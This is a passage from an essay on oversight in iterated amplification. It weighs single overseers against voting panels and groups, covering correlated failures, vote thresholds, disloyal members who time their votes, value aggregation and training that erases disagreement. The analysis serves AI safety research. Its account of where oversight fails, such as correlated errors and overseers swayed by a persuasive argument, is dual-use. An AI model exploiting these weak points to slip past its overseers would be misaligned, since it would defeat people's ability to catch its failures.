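People also disagree for many reasons besides failure. Suppose two people give different but acceptable answers to 1% of questions, while genuine failures by one of them account for about two disagreements in a million questions. Only about one alarm in 5,000 would then come from a failure, and a trillion questions would produce 10 billion alarms. The railway had less of this problem because its two programs were supposed to produce the same signals. A tree could use the same approach for costs and dates, allowing for small differences, but it would be much harder to apply to the question of how much dependability is worth.

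Designers also need a safe way to respond when two people disagree. A node can refuse to answer, but if nodes refuse often, the tree will not finish its work. Passing the dispute to a third person is reasonable if that person has different weaknesses. It is more dangerous if the two disagree because one of them read a persuasive argument, since the third person may have to read it too.

When the panel must approve or reject something, designers can adjust how many votes they require. Choosing this number according to the relative cost of wrong approvals and wrong rejections reduced Li and Hai's measure of loss from 60.3 to 52.5, and also accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.8. Requiring unanimity is not always cautious, because unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote if members' errors are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

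### What the other members cost

The designers picked the original overseer because they trusted her more than anyone else they considered, so everybody they add is probably a little less reliable. If seats are filled at random, this raises the average failure rate. For example, if she fails on one question in a million and 99 colleagues each fail on one in 10,000, the average is about one in 10,000.

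A vote tolerates weaker members better, but only if they fail on different questions. Suppose she votes with two of those colleagues. If all three fail independently, the vote fails about once in 100 million questions, a hundred times less often than she does alone. But her colleagues can outvote her when they both fail, so if more than 1% of one colleague's failures are also the other's, the vote fails more than once in a million questions, which is more often than she does alone. The students' programs shared a larger fraction of their failures than that. The average pair failed together on about 13 cases in a million, nearly 2% of the cases on which an average program failed.

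Bad faith is a separate risk. If each candidate has a one in a thousand chance of being secretly disloyal, a group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including somebody who is. If people were assigned to nodes at random, one such person would answer 10 billion questions in a tree with a trillion nodes. In votes of three, they would need an ally or an honest colleague's mistake to win, but they could wait for questions they expected a colleague to get wrong.

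A mixed group also brings back the question of whose values the final answer expresses. Three people may weigh cost against dependability differently without any of them having failed, and their majority votes may not form a coherent view, a problem that copies of one person would not have. Suppose the tree should recommend a tunnel only if it is both affordable and necessary. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is affordable but unnecessary, and the third thinks it is necessary but too expensive. A majority votes yes on each question, so the tree recommends a tunnel that two of the three members oppose.

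Designers could limit these drawbacks by using other people only for questions of fact, where an independent check is most useful and values matter least, and leaving questions of value to the original overseer. This would not protect her from an argument that changed her values, which is the failure the tree's designers find hardest to recognise.

### When the "human" is already a group

One reader of Udell's 2022 essay argued that much of this discussion wrongly assumes a single person. The reader said that in any real version of iterated amplification, the "human" would almost certainly be a group of researchers with software and outside advice, so the H in HCH would stand for a human process. Udell accepted this and thought that research groups with bylaws and good tools might be harder to corrupt than one person, though he wanted more time to consider it.

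The reply works for ordinary mistakes. A calculator prevents most arithmetic errors, a database of past projects corrects a false belief about tunnel costs, and a colleague may notice a flaw in an argument that convinced the first reader. Each of these removes questions from the failure set before anyone copies the group.

But once the designers copy the group, it has the same problem as a single overseer. If its members and tools always respond in the same way, every copy of the group fails on the same fixed set of questions. Three members of the 100-person group, copied as a unit, would still fail on the 10⁻⁷ of questions that everyone fails on, and a second copy of the trio would be no better at detecting these failures than a second copy of one person.

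Groups can also fail in ways an individual cannot. Members may defer to the most senior person, or one member may fall for an argument and then persuade the rest. Members can reduce these risks by writing down their answers separately before they talk. The reader who made the objection also saw some value in starting with a single person, because it is tempting to assume that a group will handle a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

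Training can also erase the disagreements between a group's members. If developers record only the group's final answers, the model learns to imitate the group as one agent. To keep disagreement as a warning, developers would have to record each member's answer and train the model to predict them all, or train a separate model for each member. They would then need to check that the predicted answers still differ where the people's answers did.
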